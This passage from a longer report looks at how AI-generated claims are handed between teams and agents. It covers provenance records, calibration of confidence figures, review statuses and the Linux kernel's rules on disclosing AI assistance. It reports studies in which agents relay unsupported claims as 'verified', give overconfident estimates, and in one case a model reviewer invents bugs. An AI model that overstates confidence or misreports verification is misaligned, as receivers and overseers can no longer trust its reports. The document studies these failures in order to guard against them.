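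The security team most urgently needs to know which passage supports a claim and whether anyone has checked the claim, but none of the nine questions covers either. The prompts may include some of the background material, but the record doesn't link a claim to a place in that material. Procurement could answer all nine questions truthfully without disclosing that the date came from the supplier's own staff. The confidence entry also can't be tied to a particular claim, because it gives one score for the whole output.

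Egami and Hamasaki tested their record on a different task, choosing training data. They had three larger models answer the same prompts and trained a small model on the results. When software used the recorded prompts to pick the answer that best followed the instructions, the small model met 47.30% of the requirements in a later test, compared with 45.45% when answers were picked at random. The difference is small, and the judge was another AI model whose verdicts they did not check for agreement. They also concede that publishers have little direct incentive to attach the record, since most of the benefit goes to whoever reuses the content. Senders inside a company may also have little incentive to fill in a form that mainly helps another team.

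Fields that a receiver rarely uses can still matter after something goes wrong. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend PROV to AI agents for this purpose. Each time an agent calls a model, their software records the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature, and connects them to the rest of the workflow. An investigator can then ask four kinds of question:

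- Which input led an agent to a particular decision?
- How did that decision change what happened next?
- Which later outputs did it affect?
- Where did an error start, and through which steps did it spread?

Souza and colleagues demonstrate the design on a metal 3D printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. A language model helps choose the settings for each layer, partly based on its earlier choices, so a mistake in one layer can affect those above it. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. Their preliminary evaluation shows that an investigator can use the record to answer such questions, but it doesn't measure how much time this saves.

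The third question would matter to the payroll buyer if the supplier later admitted that its questionnaire was wrong, because the company would have to find every summary and approval that relied on the questionnaire. The receiver doesn't need all this detail on the first page. A sensible arrangement would show the evidence, material and date next to the claim, and keep the settings and full prompts in a log for investigators.

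### Five agents, with and without a record

Most of these designs are supported by argument or demonstration. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) instead tested whether a record changes what happens to a claim as AI agents pass it on. They used claims from FEVER, a public collection of statements that people have checked against Wikipedia, and chose only those that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted.

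Each claim passed through five agents in turn. Every agent had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next one, but none received new evidence or any means of verifying the claim. In the text-only version, an agent saw only the previous agent's summary. In the version with a record, it also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return all of these with the claim in JSON, a machine-readable format.

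Cao and Dou ran each claim three times in every arrangement. They do not state how many claims they used, but the percentages are consistent with 500. To score the results, they used a separate language model to check whether each summary implied the original claim and whether the claim implied the summary. If both were true, the summary had kept the claim's meaning. If only the first was true, the summary had added something.

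In the mixed chain, five different models always worked in the same order.

| Step and model | Kept its meaning, text only | Kept its meaning, with record | Returned the complete record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Qwen3 8B | 93.53% | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Gemma 3 4B | 90.33% | 100% | 100% |
| 3. Llama 3.1 8B | 79.27% | 100% | 99.67% |
| 4. Mistral 7B | 41.60% | 95.80% | 64.60% |
| 5. Granite 3.3 8B | 31.33% | 95.73% | 99.93% |

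After five steps with text alone, only 31.33% of the summaries kept the original meaning. Another 28.93% kept the claim but added to it, 20.67% contradicted it, 12.33% lost it, and 6.73% kept only part of it. With the record, 95.73% kept the original meaning. Cao and Dou also split the summaries into small pieces of information and counted those that neither the original claim nor the available evidence supported. On average, 59% of a summary's pieces were unsupported with text alone, compared with 2.9% with the record.

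Claims changed less when one model did all five steps. Averaged over the five models, 62.67% of claims kept their meaning when the agents passed on only the text, and 96.95% did when they included the record. The agents returned a complete record in 84% to 94% of outputs, depending on the step.

These are large differences, but the record may not have caused all of them. The agents with the record also had a different prompt and form. A model is more likely to copy a claim when the form has a space for it than when it is asked for a summary. In the first three steps of the mixed chain with the record, the average distance in meaning from the original was 0.000, as one would expect if the models had copied the claims almost word for word. Cao and Dou did not test a form that contained only the claim, which would have separated the effect of the form from that of the information in it. They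 also did not remove one field at a time, so the experiment can't show whether the source, the evidence, the support status or the history contributed to the differences.

The result may also not hold for larger models, which may paraphrase more faithfully without a record. All five models tested are small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models always ran in the same order, so it is hard to explain the sharp fall at step four, which accounts for more than half the total loss in the text-only chain. Mistral may summarise poorly, or any model in that position might have done badly with text that three others had already rewritten.

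Every claim in the test was also unsupported, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would treat well-supported claims differently from weak ones. Getting them to do so is the main reason for giving them the record. A claim that reaches the fifth agent intact is still unsupported, and Cao and Dou state that their system neither verifies claims nor stops them.

In the 64.60% figure, an output counted as complete only if it was valid JSON and had the correct status, source, evidence and history, so some failures may have been formatting errors. The rise to 99.93% at the next step does not show that lost information was restored, because each check compared an agent's output with the record supplied at that step. Adding up the failures at all five steps shows that between 64.2% and 64.6% of runs passed every check. It would be safer for ordinary software to carry the record and for the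 model to write only the parts that need writing.

### Copied evidence and double counting

A receiver who combines several reports needs to know where each one got its information, even if every claim arrives word for word. Suppose the security team receives a second summary, from the finance team's AI system, which also gives March 2027 as the expiry date. The wording could be the same either way, but the agreement is good evidence if finance looked the certificate up in the issuing body's register and adds almost nothing if finance's system read the same questionnaire.

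A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a report. It is the probability of receiving the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. A ratio of 4 means that the report is four times as likely when the claim is true. To combine independent reports, the receiver multiplies the starting odds by each ratio:

final odds = starting odds × first ratio × second ratio.

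If the odds start even, two independent reports that each have a likelihood ratio of 4 raise them to 16 to 1 (1 × 4 × 4), a probability of about 94%. If the second report is a copy of the first, it would look the same whether the claim was true or false, so its ratio is 1 and the final odds are 4 to 1 (1 × 4 × 1), or 80%.

A receiver who mistakes the copy for an independent report will expect to be wrong about once in 17 cases but will be wrong once in five. If the company approved purchases at 90%, counting the copy would be enough to get the order approved. The error grows with the number of copies. Five copies counted as independent reports would give odds of 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%, while the evidence would still justify only 80%.

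Researchers who review medical and scientific studies already guard against double counting, because one study can appear in several publications. Moghaddam and Alipour warn that mishandling such reports can lead to this error. They recommend that software look for duplicates first and that a person then examine the unclear cases and any group of reports that may come from the same study.

To find a copy, the receiver has to recognise when two records describe the same document. Procurement may list it as "supplier security questionnaire" and finance as "vendor_form_final.pdf". A person or program has to notice the match, and can then record it in W3C's PROV by linking the two descriptions as alternates or marking one as a particular version of the other.

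Some reports are only partly independent. If both teams gave the blurred scan to the same model, the two runs might misread the last digit in the same way. The correct odds would then probably lie between 4 to 1 and 16 to 1. Lineage can't determine the exact figure, but if it shows that the scan and the model were the same, the security team knows to look for a different kind of evidence. When the lineage is missing, it is safer to count agreeing reports as one until someone shows that they have separate origins.

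## Stating confidence so that the next person can use it

The security team now knows that the March 2027 date came from a questionnaire, but still has to decide how much to rely on that date. Suppose procurement adds the note "confidence: 95%". A sender can get such a figure in at least five ways, and each measures something different.

### Where the figure comes from

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software can sometimes read these probabilities, for instance for the "7" in "2027". They measure how likely the model was to write that token given everything it had already written, not how likely the date is to be right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that if a model's written reasoning has already concluded that the answer is C, this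 biases the probability of C in its final answer. They could not get usable token probabilities from DeepSeek or for OpenAI's o3, so a sender may not have this option.

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its output, and tends to favor round numbers, as people do. When Michael and colleagues asked models to predict lifespans, 91.4% of chat models' confidence estimates were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. For GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, the stated figures were about as accurate as the token probabilities, and often slightly better. However, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested a small agent that had not been trained to estimate its confidence, and found that a measure based on its token probabilities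 predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three test environments.

A sender can also run the model many times and see whether the answers agree. Shi and colleagues ran a model 20 times on each question, grouped the answers by meaning and calculated their entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of runs in group i. If all 20 runs read the blurred expiry year as 2027, H is 0. If 18 read 2027 and two read 2021, H is about 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69. This measures how stable the answer is. A model that misreads the digit in the same way every time will be unanimous and wrong.

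A separate checker, usually another model, can review the finished output and estimate the chance that it is right. The estimate depends on how convincing the output looks to the checker and what evidence it can access. A program that compares the date with the issuing body's register would provide much better evidence than a model that rereads the questionnaire.

Finally, a person can make the estimate. The buyer may know things that aren't in the files, such as how careful this supplier has been. But people are often overconfident on difficult questions, so a human estimate needs a track record as much as a model's does.

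### Calibration and its limits

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that turn out correct. If a sender marks 100 claims at 80%, about 80 of them should be right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts the claims into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

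ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of claims in group m and N is the total. Here is an invented example with 100 claims.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 15 points | 9 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 10 | 7 (70%) | 20 points | 2 points |
| All | 100 | 76 (76%) | | 11 points |

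The ECE is 11 points, or 0.11. Average confidence is 83%, so the sender is overconfident by only 7 points overall. The ECE is higher because the claims marked 50% were correct more than half the time, and errors in opposite directions do not cancel out in the ECE.

A low ECE doesn't make a figure useful for choosing what to check. A sender who wrote "76%" beside each of these claims would have an ECE of zero, but the receiver couldn't tell which 24 were likely to be wrong. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct item received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

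### Measurements of models answering questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following a plan they had registered in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

The average doesn't show the difference between hard and easy questions. In one test, the models predicted how long a person of a given age and sex would live and gave the probability that their guess would be within a set number of years. Official life tables supplied the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the question got easier, but by too little, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people.

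In the same test, the reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. This is encouraging, but the difficulty of reading a blurred scan may not be as obvious as that of answering a lifespan question. Michael and colleagues also dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe", because their plan had no way to score them. In a real handoff, the receiver might have needed those hedges.

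Newer models have also been poorly calibrated on very hard questions. The *Humanity's Last Exam* page on Kris Yotam's wiki reproduces February 2026 results, credited to Scale AI, for the benchmark of that name. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 45.9% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 46% and GPT-5 Pro one of 49%. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, because they would cause confident correct answers to be marked wrong. An outside review in 2025 suggested that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

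### Measurements of agents

An agent has to estimate whether a whole series of actions will succeed, which appears to be harder. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent using the same model then reviewed each finished change and estimated the probability that it was correct. In another version, the researchers told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

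| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate, ordinary review | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-hunting review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points and cost a little over twice as much. But GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad changes, so it had become more pessimistic without getting better at telling them apart. The other two models seemed to get better at telling them apart, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

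Agreement among several models does not necessarily make an estimate more reliable. Before any work began, the three models predicted whether each task would succeed. Their predictions matched in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those matching predictions were right. With the bug-hunting prompt, their predictions matched in 44% of cases, and 38% of those were right. A receiver who treats three optimistic estimates as independent evidence makes the same mistake as one who counts a copied report twice.

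A pilot study in *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools that bring in outside evidence, such as web search, systematically made agents overconfident. That risk is one reason to record what the tool returned as well as the agent's confidence after reading it.

### Correcting the figure

An organisation that logs stated confidence and later outcomes can correct the figures before passing them on. In the invented table, claims marked 95% were right 80% of the time, so the next sender should write 80%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) supports this approach. All three prompting methods in the study produced confidence figures well above the agents' actual success rates, and the paper concludes that such figures can rank cases but need recalibration before being used as probabilities.

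Recalibration cannot add information that the original confidence figures lacked. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, a standard statistical correction reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so the corrected figures would still be a weak guide to which changes to check.

Training may improve calibration more. Hathidara trained a small model to state its confidence at each step of a task and scored every statement against the final result. The basic score was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent with a 70% chance of success gets the best expected score by stating 70%. In live runs of a simulated household task, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

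On recorded runs in three environments, training raised the AUROC of the agent's confidence from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of that gain came from simple clues, since a predictor using only the step number and output length scored 0.79 to 0.86. After Hathidara removed the effect of those clues, the trained confidence still scored 0.63 to 0.81. The agent had mainly learned to recognise tasks it was likely to fail, and was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

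### How accurate a label has to be

In the earlier example of 100 claims, a receiver with time for 50 checks left 10.25 expected errors by choosing at random, and 4.4 when 80% of the weak and strong labels were right. A formula extends this to labels of any accuracy. If each label is right with probability a, whichever kind of claim it describes, and the receiver checks the 50 claims labelled weak, then on average

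errors left = 50a × 0.01 + 50(1 − a) × 0.40 = 20 − 19.5a.

The first term covers the strong claims left unchecked, and the second covers the weak claims that were missed. If the labels are right 60% of the time, 8.3 errors remain. Labels no more accurate than a coin toss give no advantage over checking at random.

The 80% figure is an assumption, and current agents may not reach it. In this example, labels that are right 80% of the time have an AUROC of about 0.68. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested before and after a task scored between 0.51 and 0.64. Labels that accurate would leave between roughly 5.7 and 9.9 errors, so the benefit ranges from substantial to almost nothing. Those scores come from programming tasks, which are very different from claims in a document, so a team should check a sample of its own labels before using them to decide what to skip.

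### When the doubt stays with the sender

Even a well-calibrated estimate is no use to a receiver who never gets it. Shi and colleagues argue that the formats agents use to pass on work routinely remove such estimates. In their example, an agent choosing between three search queries might give them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, or of 36%, 34% and 30%. It sends the first query in both cases, so the next component receives the same text whether the choice was clear or almost a tie.

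The term "confidence laundering" describes what happens when a doubtful choice arrives as a complete form or a valid command, and the receiver mistakes its tidy format for a sign that somebody has settled the question.

Shi and colleagues compared several models and found that, for every model tested, the receiving model was less overconfident when it got a signal of the sender's uncertainty than when it got none. They describe their method only briefly, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It also doesn't establish whether receivers became more careful with the doubtful outputs or trusted all outputs less.

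A more detailed experiment compared ways of passing on uncertainty. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, searched the web and answered questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts to answer. The researchers labelled a question uncertain if the model's answers varied widely over 20 runs. A receiving program then had to predict that label from what the sender passed on.

| What the receiver got | AUROC | Accuracy |
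|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a single score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracy figures look better than they are. Across the 600 questions for which the paper reports the share, about 79% counted as uncertain. If the same cut-off applied here, a program that called every answer uncertain would have been as accurate as the written description and more accurate than the single score. AUROC is the fairer comparison because a program can't score well on it by giving every answer the same label.

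### Is a single number enough?

The experiment shows that the particular score it tested was a poor one. Shi and colleagues take the results as support for their broader claim that a single number loses too much, but the results don't establish that every score must be poor. The label that the receiver had to predict was itself based on a number, the entropy of the 20 answers. If the sender had passed on that entropy, the receiver could have recovered the label almost perfectly.

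Their argument about what the receiver should do next is more persuasive. Suppose procurement is 70% sure that the certificate is acceptable. If the doubt comes from the blurred digit, the security team needs a better scan. If it comes from the data centre, a better scan won't help and the team has to wait for the supplier's reply. The number is the same in both cases, so the team can't tell which action would help unless procurement also gives the reason for its doubt.

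As a remedy, Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the model's internal state, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. This had the highest AUROC in their test, but it requires access to the sending model's internals and a receiving model that can interpret them. They acknowledge that this may rule out closed models and mixed systems, and that people would still need a readable summary. Suppliers are unlikely to give customers access to their models' internals, and auditors can't work from raw lists of numbers.

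A written reason works with any model and with people. It is less complete than the model's internal state, and a model may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer. The internal state did better at predicting whether the model's answers would vary, but that is different from predicting whether they were wrong. For most handoffs, a number with a written reason is therefore the better choice. Internal states may be worth testing inside a single system where one team controls both models.

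### Confidence over several steps

A receiver at the end of a chain may see only the confidence of the last step. Suppose that five steps each have a 95% chance of being right and that the final result is right only if all five are. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

or 77%. In practice, errors are often related, for instance when several steps use the same blurred scan. If nothing is known about how they are related, the chance can be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

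Suppose a five-step chain runs 100 times and each step fails in five of those runs. If all the steps fail in the same five runs, the other 95 succeed. If no two steps fail in the same run, 25 runs fail and 75 succeed. For n steps, each with an error rate e, the chain's success rate is at least 1 − ne (or zero if that is negative) and at most 1 − e. With ten steps at 95%, the range is 50% to 95%, and the rate is about 60% if the steps fail independently.

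The record should also state what each 95% assumes. If it means "95% likely to be right, provided that every earlier step was right", multiplying the figures gives 77% whether or not the steps are independent. A checker that sees only its own step will usually estimate something closer to this conditional probability, because it takes its input as given.

Overconfidence makes the result much worse. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence exceeded accuracy by nine points on average. With a similar gap, a step that states 95% is right 86% of the time, and five independent steps all succeed only 47% of the time. The last step would still report 95%. Each step should therefore pass on the earlier figures with its own, and whoever combines them should state what they assumed about dependence between the steps.

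### Likelihood and confidence in ICD 203

Intelligence agencies have tried to standardise such statements for decades. An article published by the CIA describes how the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in January 1976 with percentages in two of its major product lines. The current US rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually known as ICD 203, from the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies. An analyst who describes how likely something is must use one of these sets of terms:

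| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

ICD 203 separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the basis for that judgement, such as the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence that an unfamiliar supplier has a 50% chance of delivering on time. The confidence value in a handoff record corresponds to what ICD 203 calls likelihood, while the record's method and reason for doubt cover much of what it calls confidence. Organisations should agree on what "high confidence" means before they exchange records that use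 the term.

The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. NIU, the US intelligence community's university, reports that senior readers' questions showed confusion when assessments did this. Putting the two in separate fields on a form avoids the problem. But Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) object to treating them as independent, because a 99% likelihood leaves so little room for error that pairing it with low confidence makes no sense.

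Bands are easier to use consistently than invented percentages, but they are too wide to combine across a long chain of steps. If five independent steps are each "very likely" to be correct, the chance that all five are correct could be anywhere from 33% to 77%. A sender who has a measured figure should pass it on and use the band only as a label.

### The NATO rating and how people apply it

NATO's system, the Admiralty Code, dates from the 1940s and gives each report a letter and a number. The letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the number rates the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the rater cannot judge. An improbable report from a usually reliable source would be rated B5.

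The "cannot judge" codes would suit AI output well, because they let a sender admit to having no track record instead of guessing. The letter is harder to apply because, in the certificate example, it could describe the AI system, the questionnaire or the supplier's staff, and these might deserve different ratings. The sender would need to state in the handoff record which one the letter rates.

People have not applied the code very consistently. The two ratings are supposed to be independent, but a 1968 study found that raters mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. If the number nearly always matches the letter, it adds little information.

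Readers also interpret the codes inconsistently. In a 1975 experiment, Samet gave US army captains reports with different codes and asked which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. Samet also asked them separately to give a probability for each code. In about a third of cases, the two answers conflicted or the probabilities were tied, and the vast majority of the captains were inconsistent at least some of the time. Mandel and colleagues (2023) later found that analysts who rated the same item twice were less consistent when its letter and number gave opposing ratings, as in A5 or E1.

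Two separate ratings should be most useful in these mixed cases. The 2023 study used small samples, and none of this research concerned AI output. Still, the research suggests that an organisation should test a rating scale on the people who will fill it in and read it, and that a code alone gives them too little information.

### A confidence field for the certificate

A usable field needs four entries: a value or band, the method behind it, the reason for doubt, and what would settle it. The last entry has a precedent in ICD 203, which asks analysts to identify, where appropriate, indicators that would change their level of uncertainty. Procurement could fill in the field like this for two of its claims:

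| Entry | The certificate is valid until March 2027 | The certificate covers the payroll service |
|---|---|---|
| Value or band | 80–95% | Not estimated |
| Method | Buyer's judgement after comparing the questionnaire with the scan; no track record | None |
| Reason for doubt | The supplier's staff gave the date, and the last digit on the scan is blurred | The certificate names one data centre, and the supplier has not confirmed that payroll runs there |
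| What would settle it | The issuing body's register | The supplier's written reply, checked against the certificate |

If an AI system supplies the value, the method entry should include the model's name, whether the figure is the model's own estimate or the result of repeated runs, and the model's past accuracy on similar claims if anyone has measured it. For the second claim, "Not estimated" is accurate, and procurement should not make up a percentage to fill the space. The security team can already see whom to ask and what to ask for in the two entries below it.

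## Recording what has been reviewed, by whom and against what

The security team can see from procurement's confidence entries how doubtful each claim is, but it also needs to know what someone has already checked. If procurement marked the summary "reviewed" because the buyer had checked its spelling, the security team could easily think somebody had compared the date with the certificate.

A useful entry records who did the review, which part they looked at, what evidence they compared it with, when they did it, and which version they used. The lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm* told the special master that the citations had been "addressed and updated", although they had confirmed only two replacements. An entry such as "two replacement citations confirmed, the rest not rechecked" would have been hardly any longer and much harder to misread.

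### A scale of seven statuses

A short scale keeps people from inventing their own words for each check. The table lists seven statuses, each with a fictional entry from the certificate example.

| Status | Meaning | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | Nobody has checked it | Version 1, no checks |
| Checked by machine | A program or model ran a stated test | Expiry date is in the future; approval program, 3 June, version 2 |
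| Read by a person | Someone read it without comparing it with evidence | Spelling and layout only; buyer, 3 June, version 2 |
| Verified against the source | Someone compared a claim with named evidence | Expiry date matches the issuing body's register; security analyst, 5 June, version 2 |
| Approved for a stated use | Someone with the authority accepted it for one purpose | Trial with invented employee data only; head of security, 6 June, version 2 |
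| Disputed | Someone has given a reason to doubt it, and nobody has settled the matter | Analyst reads the year on the scan as 2021; 5 June, version 2 |
| Withdrawn | The sender no longer stands behind it | Supplier has corrected its questionnaire; procurement, 9 June, version 2 |

One review status doesn't necessarily imply another. A manager may approve a summary that nobody has verified, and one person may later dispute a claim that another verified. The record should therefore keep every entry, not just the latest or most impressive one. Each entry should also include the version number of the output reviewed, because a later edit can make the review invalid.

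The meaning of "verified against the source" depends heavily on the evidence entry. If an analyst checks the March 2027 date against the questionnaire, this shows only that the AI system copied the date correctly. The analyst would have to check the register to find out whether the supplier's staff wrote the right date.

"Checked by machine" covers an even wider range, from a program that looks up a certificate number to a model that rereads the summary and rates it plausible. *Citation Needed* (Tabba, 2026), a conference abstract, describes Sashiko, a model-based reviewer that comments on proposed changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Sashiko finds real bugs, but in difficult parts of the code it also confidently reports bugs based on hardware details that don't exist. Someone then has to spend time disproving them. An entry for a machine check should therefore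 name the tool and the test, and record whether a person has confirmed anything the tool reported.

An explicit "unreviewed" entry is more useful than an empty field. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that automated approvers approve actions more readily once a handoff has lost the mark "unverified". A program can also act on an explicit entry more easily than on a gap. The scale as a whole is based on design judgment, not on an experiment.

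### Review and approval in the Linux kernel

A review is an opinion about whether something is sound, whereas an approval permits somebody to use it. An analyst may find no fault with a supplier that the company doesn't approve because it can't afford them, and a manager may approve work with a small known fault to meet a deadline. If one field covers both review and approval, a later reader can't tell whether the manager thought the work was right or merely good enough for that purpose.

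Kernel developers have worked with this distinction for almost two decades. They send proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, and a maintainer responsible for the affected part of the kernel decides whether to accept each one. People record their role in short tags at the end of the patch.

One of these, Reviewed-by, came into use before anyone had agreed what it meant. In *RFC*, a request for comments on the kernel mailing list, Corbet (2007) therefore proposed a written statement that a reviewer would make by offering the tag. This could be read to mean that only a maintainer or an "important" person could give it. In *Re*, a reply to the proposal, Dreier (2007) argued that anyone should be able to give the tag, and that its weight in the final decision could depend on who had given it.

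The definition in the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* follows the same line. Any interested reviewer who has done the work may offer the tag. It states the reviewer's opinion that the patch is an appropriate change with no serious technical problems remaining. Other tags record different facts:

| Tag | What it records | What a reader can't conclude from it |
|---|---|---|
| Cc | The named person had an opportunity to comment | That they read the patch |
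| Tested-by | The named person tested the patch successfully in some environment | That it works in other environments |
| Reviewed-by | The named person carried out a technical review and found no serious remaining problem | That a maintainer will accept the patch |
| Signed-off-by | The named person certifies the origin of the contribution and answers for it | That anyone else has checked it |

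Every tag in the table except Cc requires some action by the person named before someone may add it. Office email has no such rule, so a colleague who was only copied on a message can easily be counted as a reviewer.

A change can be reviewed without being approved. In July 2026, Christian Brauner proposed a small change to the kernel's rules on AI tools. Three developers had already given it a Reviewed-by tag when Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* wrote that he was still nervous about applying it, because he didn't think it was his role to set such a policy. Corbet maintains the kernel's documentation, so he could technically have made the change. He asked the project's technical advisory board whether it agreed, because the three reviews didn't show that.

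The replies also show how little a tag reveals about the effort behind it. One developer added a Reviewed-by with the comment "LGTM" (looks good to me), and another with "I'm fine with either way." That may be enough for an eight-line change to a text document, but a reader who later sees only the tags can't distinguish these reviews from a week's work on difficult code. The kernel's tag names the reviewer and stays with one patch, but it has no entry for scope or evidence, so an organisation that borrows it would need to add both.

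### The kernel's rule for marking AI assistance

The Linux kernel documentation sets out the rules for AI-assisted patches in *AI Coding Assistants*, which came out with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). An AI agent may not add a Signed-off-by tag. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code and sign it off personally. The rules also require an Assisted-by tag naming the AI tool and model version. *[PATCH] docs*, a proposed addition to the general guide for contributors, warns that leaving out the Assisted-by tag may impede a patch's acceptance.

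The sign-off rule remains, but the Assisted-by tag is likely to be dropped. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that about 30 senior developers agreed to drop it at a meeting in Prague on 8 October 2026, and that Sasha Levin posted a patch to remove the requirement the next day. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) treats the removal as practically settled, but Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 16 October.

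The main reason was that few people used the tag. Linux Stans, citing the news site LWN, reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the 7.3 development cycle carried it, or about 10%. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. If 90% of the changes had also involved AI, then 80 of every 90 untagged changes, or 89%, would have been AI-assisted. This is only an illustration, because the guess was about people rather than changes, but it shows why reviewers could learn almost nothing from a missing tag.

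Some maintainers did find it useful to know when someone had used a language model. Greg Kroah-Hartman, quoted in *Re* (2026), a message in the July debate, wanted a "signal" of this so that he could review the patch accordingly. Another developer in the same thread used the information to decide how to review a patch and how urgently, but didn't need a formal tag for it. Attendees at the October meeting suggested putting it in the cover letter that introduces a set of patches.

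An earlier case supports the maintainers who wanted to know. Levin had submitted a patch to kernel 6.15 without disclosing that a language model wrote all of it. SoylentNews, reposting an article from Tom's Hardware, reports that the patch slowed the kernel down even though people had reviewed and tested it. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, admitted that the review had been inadequate, partly because the patch carried no AI label. The case shows how a missing source entry may affect later review, though one patch can't show that a label would have led anyone to find the fault.

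Laurent Pinchart objected to dropping the tag without a replacement, arguing that a rule tells contributors what the project expects, even if some ignore it. Torvalds replied that he expects people to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. Corbet argued at the meeting that the project should either enforce the requirement or drop it. For a handoff record, Corbet's point is the most practical, because a field that senders can leave blank without consequence will soon have so many blanks that receivers stop reading it. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead, which would at least have removed the ambiguity of a blank, as an explicit "unreviewed" does.

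In the July discussion of Brauner's proposal, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing what the model had done, such as design, code and tests. A reviewer can use this more directly than the model's name. If the same model wrote both the code and its tests, it may have misunderstood the task in the same way both times, so passing the tests is weaker evidence that the code is right.

### What a passed review is worth

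Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 claims and 8% of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of the wrong claims and mistakenly rejects 5% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong claims | Good claims | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 56 | 46 | 102 |
| Passed | 24 | 874 | 898 |

Of the 898 claims that pass, 24 (2.7%) are wrong. The review has cut the error rate by about two thirds, but a receiver who relies on 100 passed claims should still expect two or three errors.

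With e for the error rate before the review, c for the share of errors caught and r for the share of good claims wrongly rejected, the general formula is

error rate after review = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)].

The same reviewer's approval gives more assurance when the material had fewer errors to begin with. If 20% of the claims were wrong before review, 7.3% of those that passed would be wrong. If only 2% were wrong before review, 0.6% would be. "Passed review" therefore means little without some idea of how good the work was beforehand, which is another reason to keep the source entry next to the review entry.

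The catch rate matters just as much. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors instead of 70% leaves 6.0%, and one who reads only for spelling will probably miss errors of fact. Few organisations know their reviewers' catch rate, but they can estimate it by adding known errors to a sample of work, with the reviewers' agreement, and counting how many the reviewers find.

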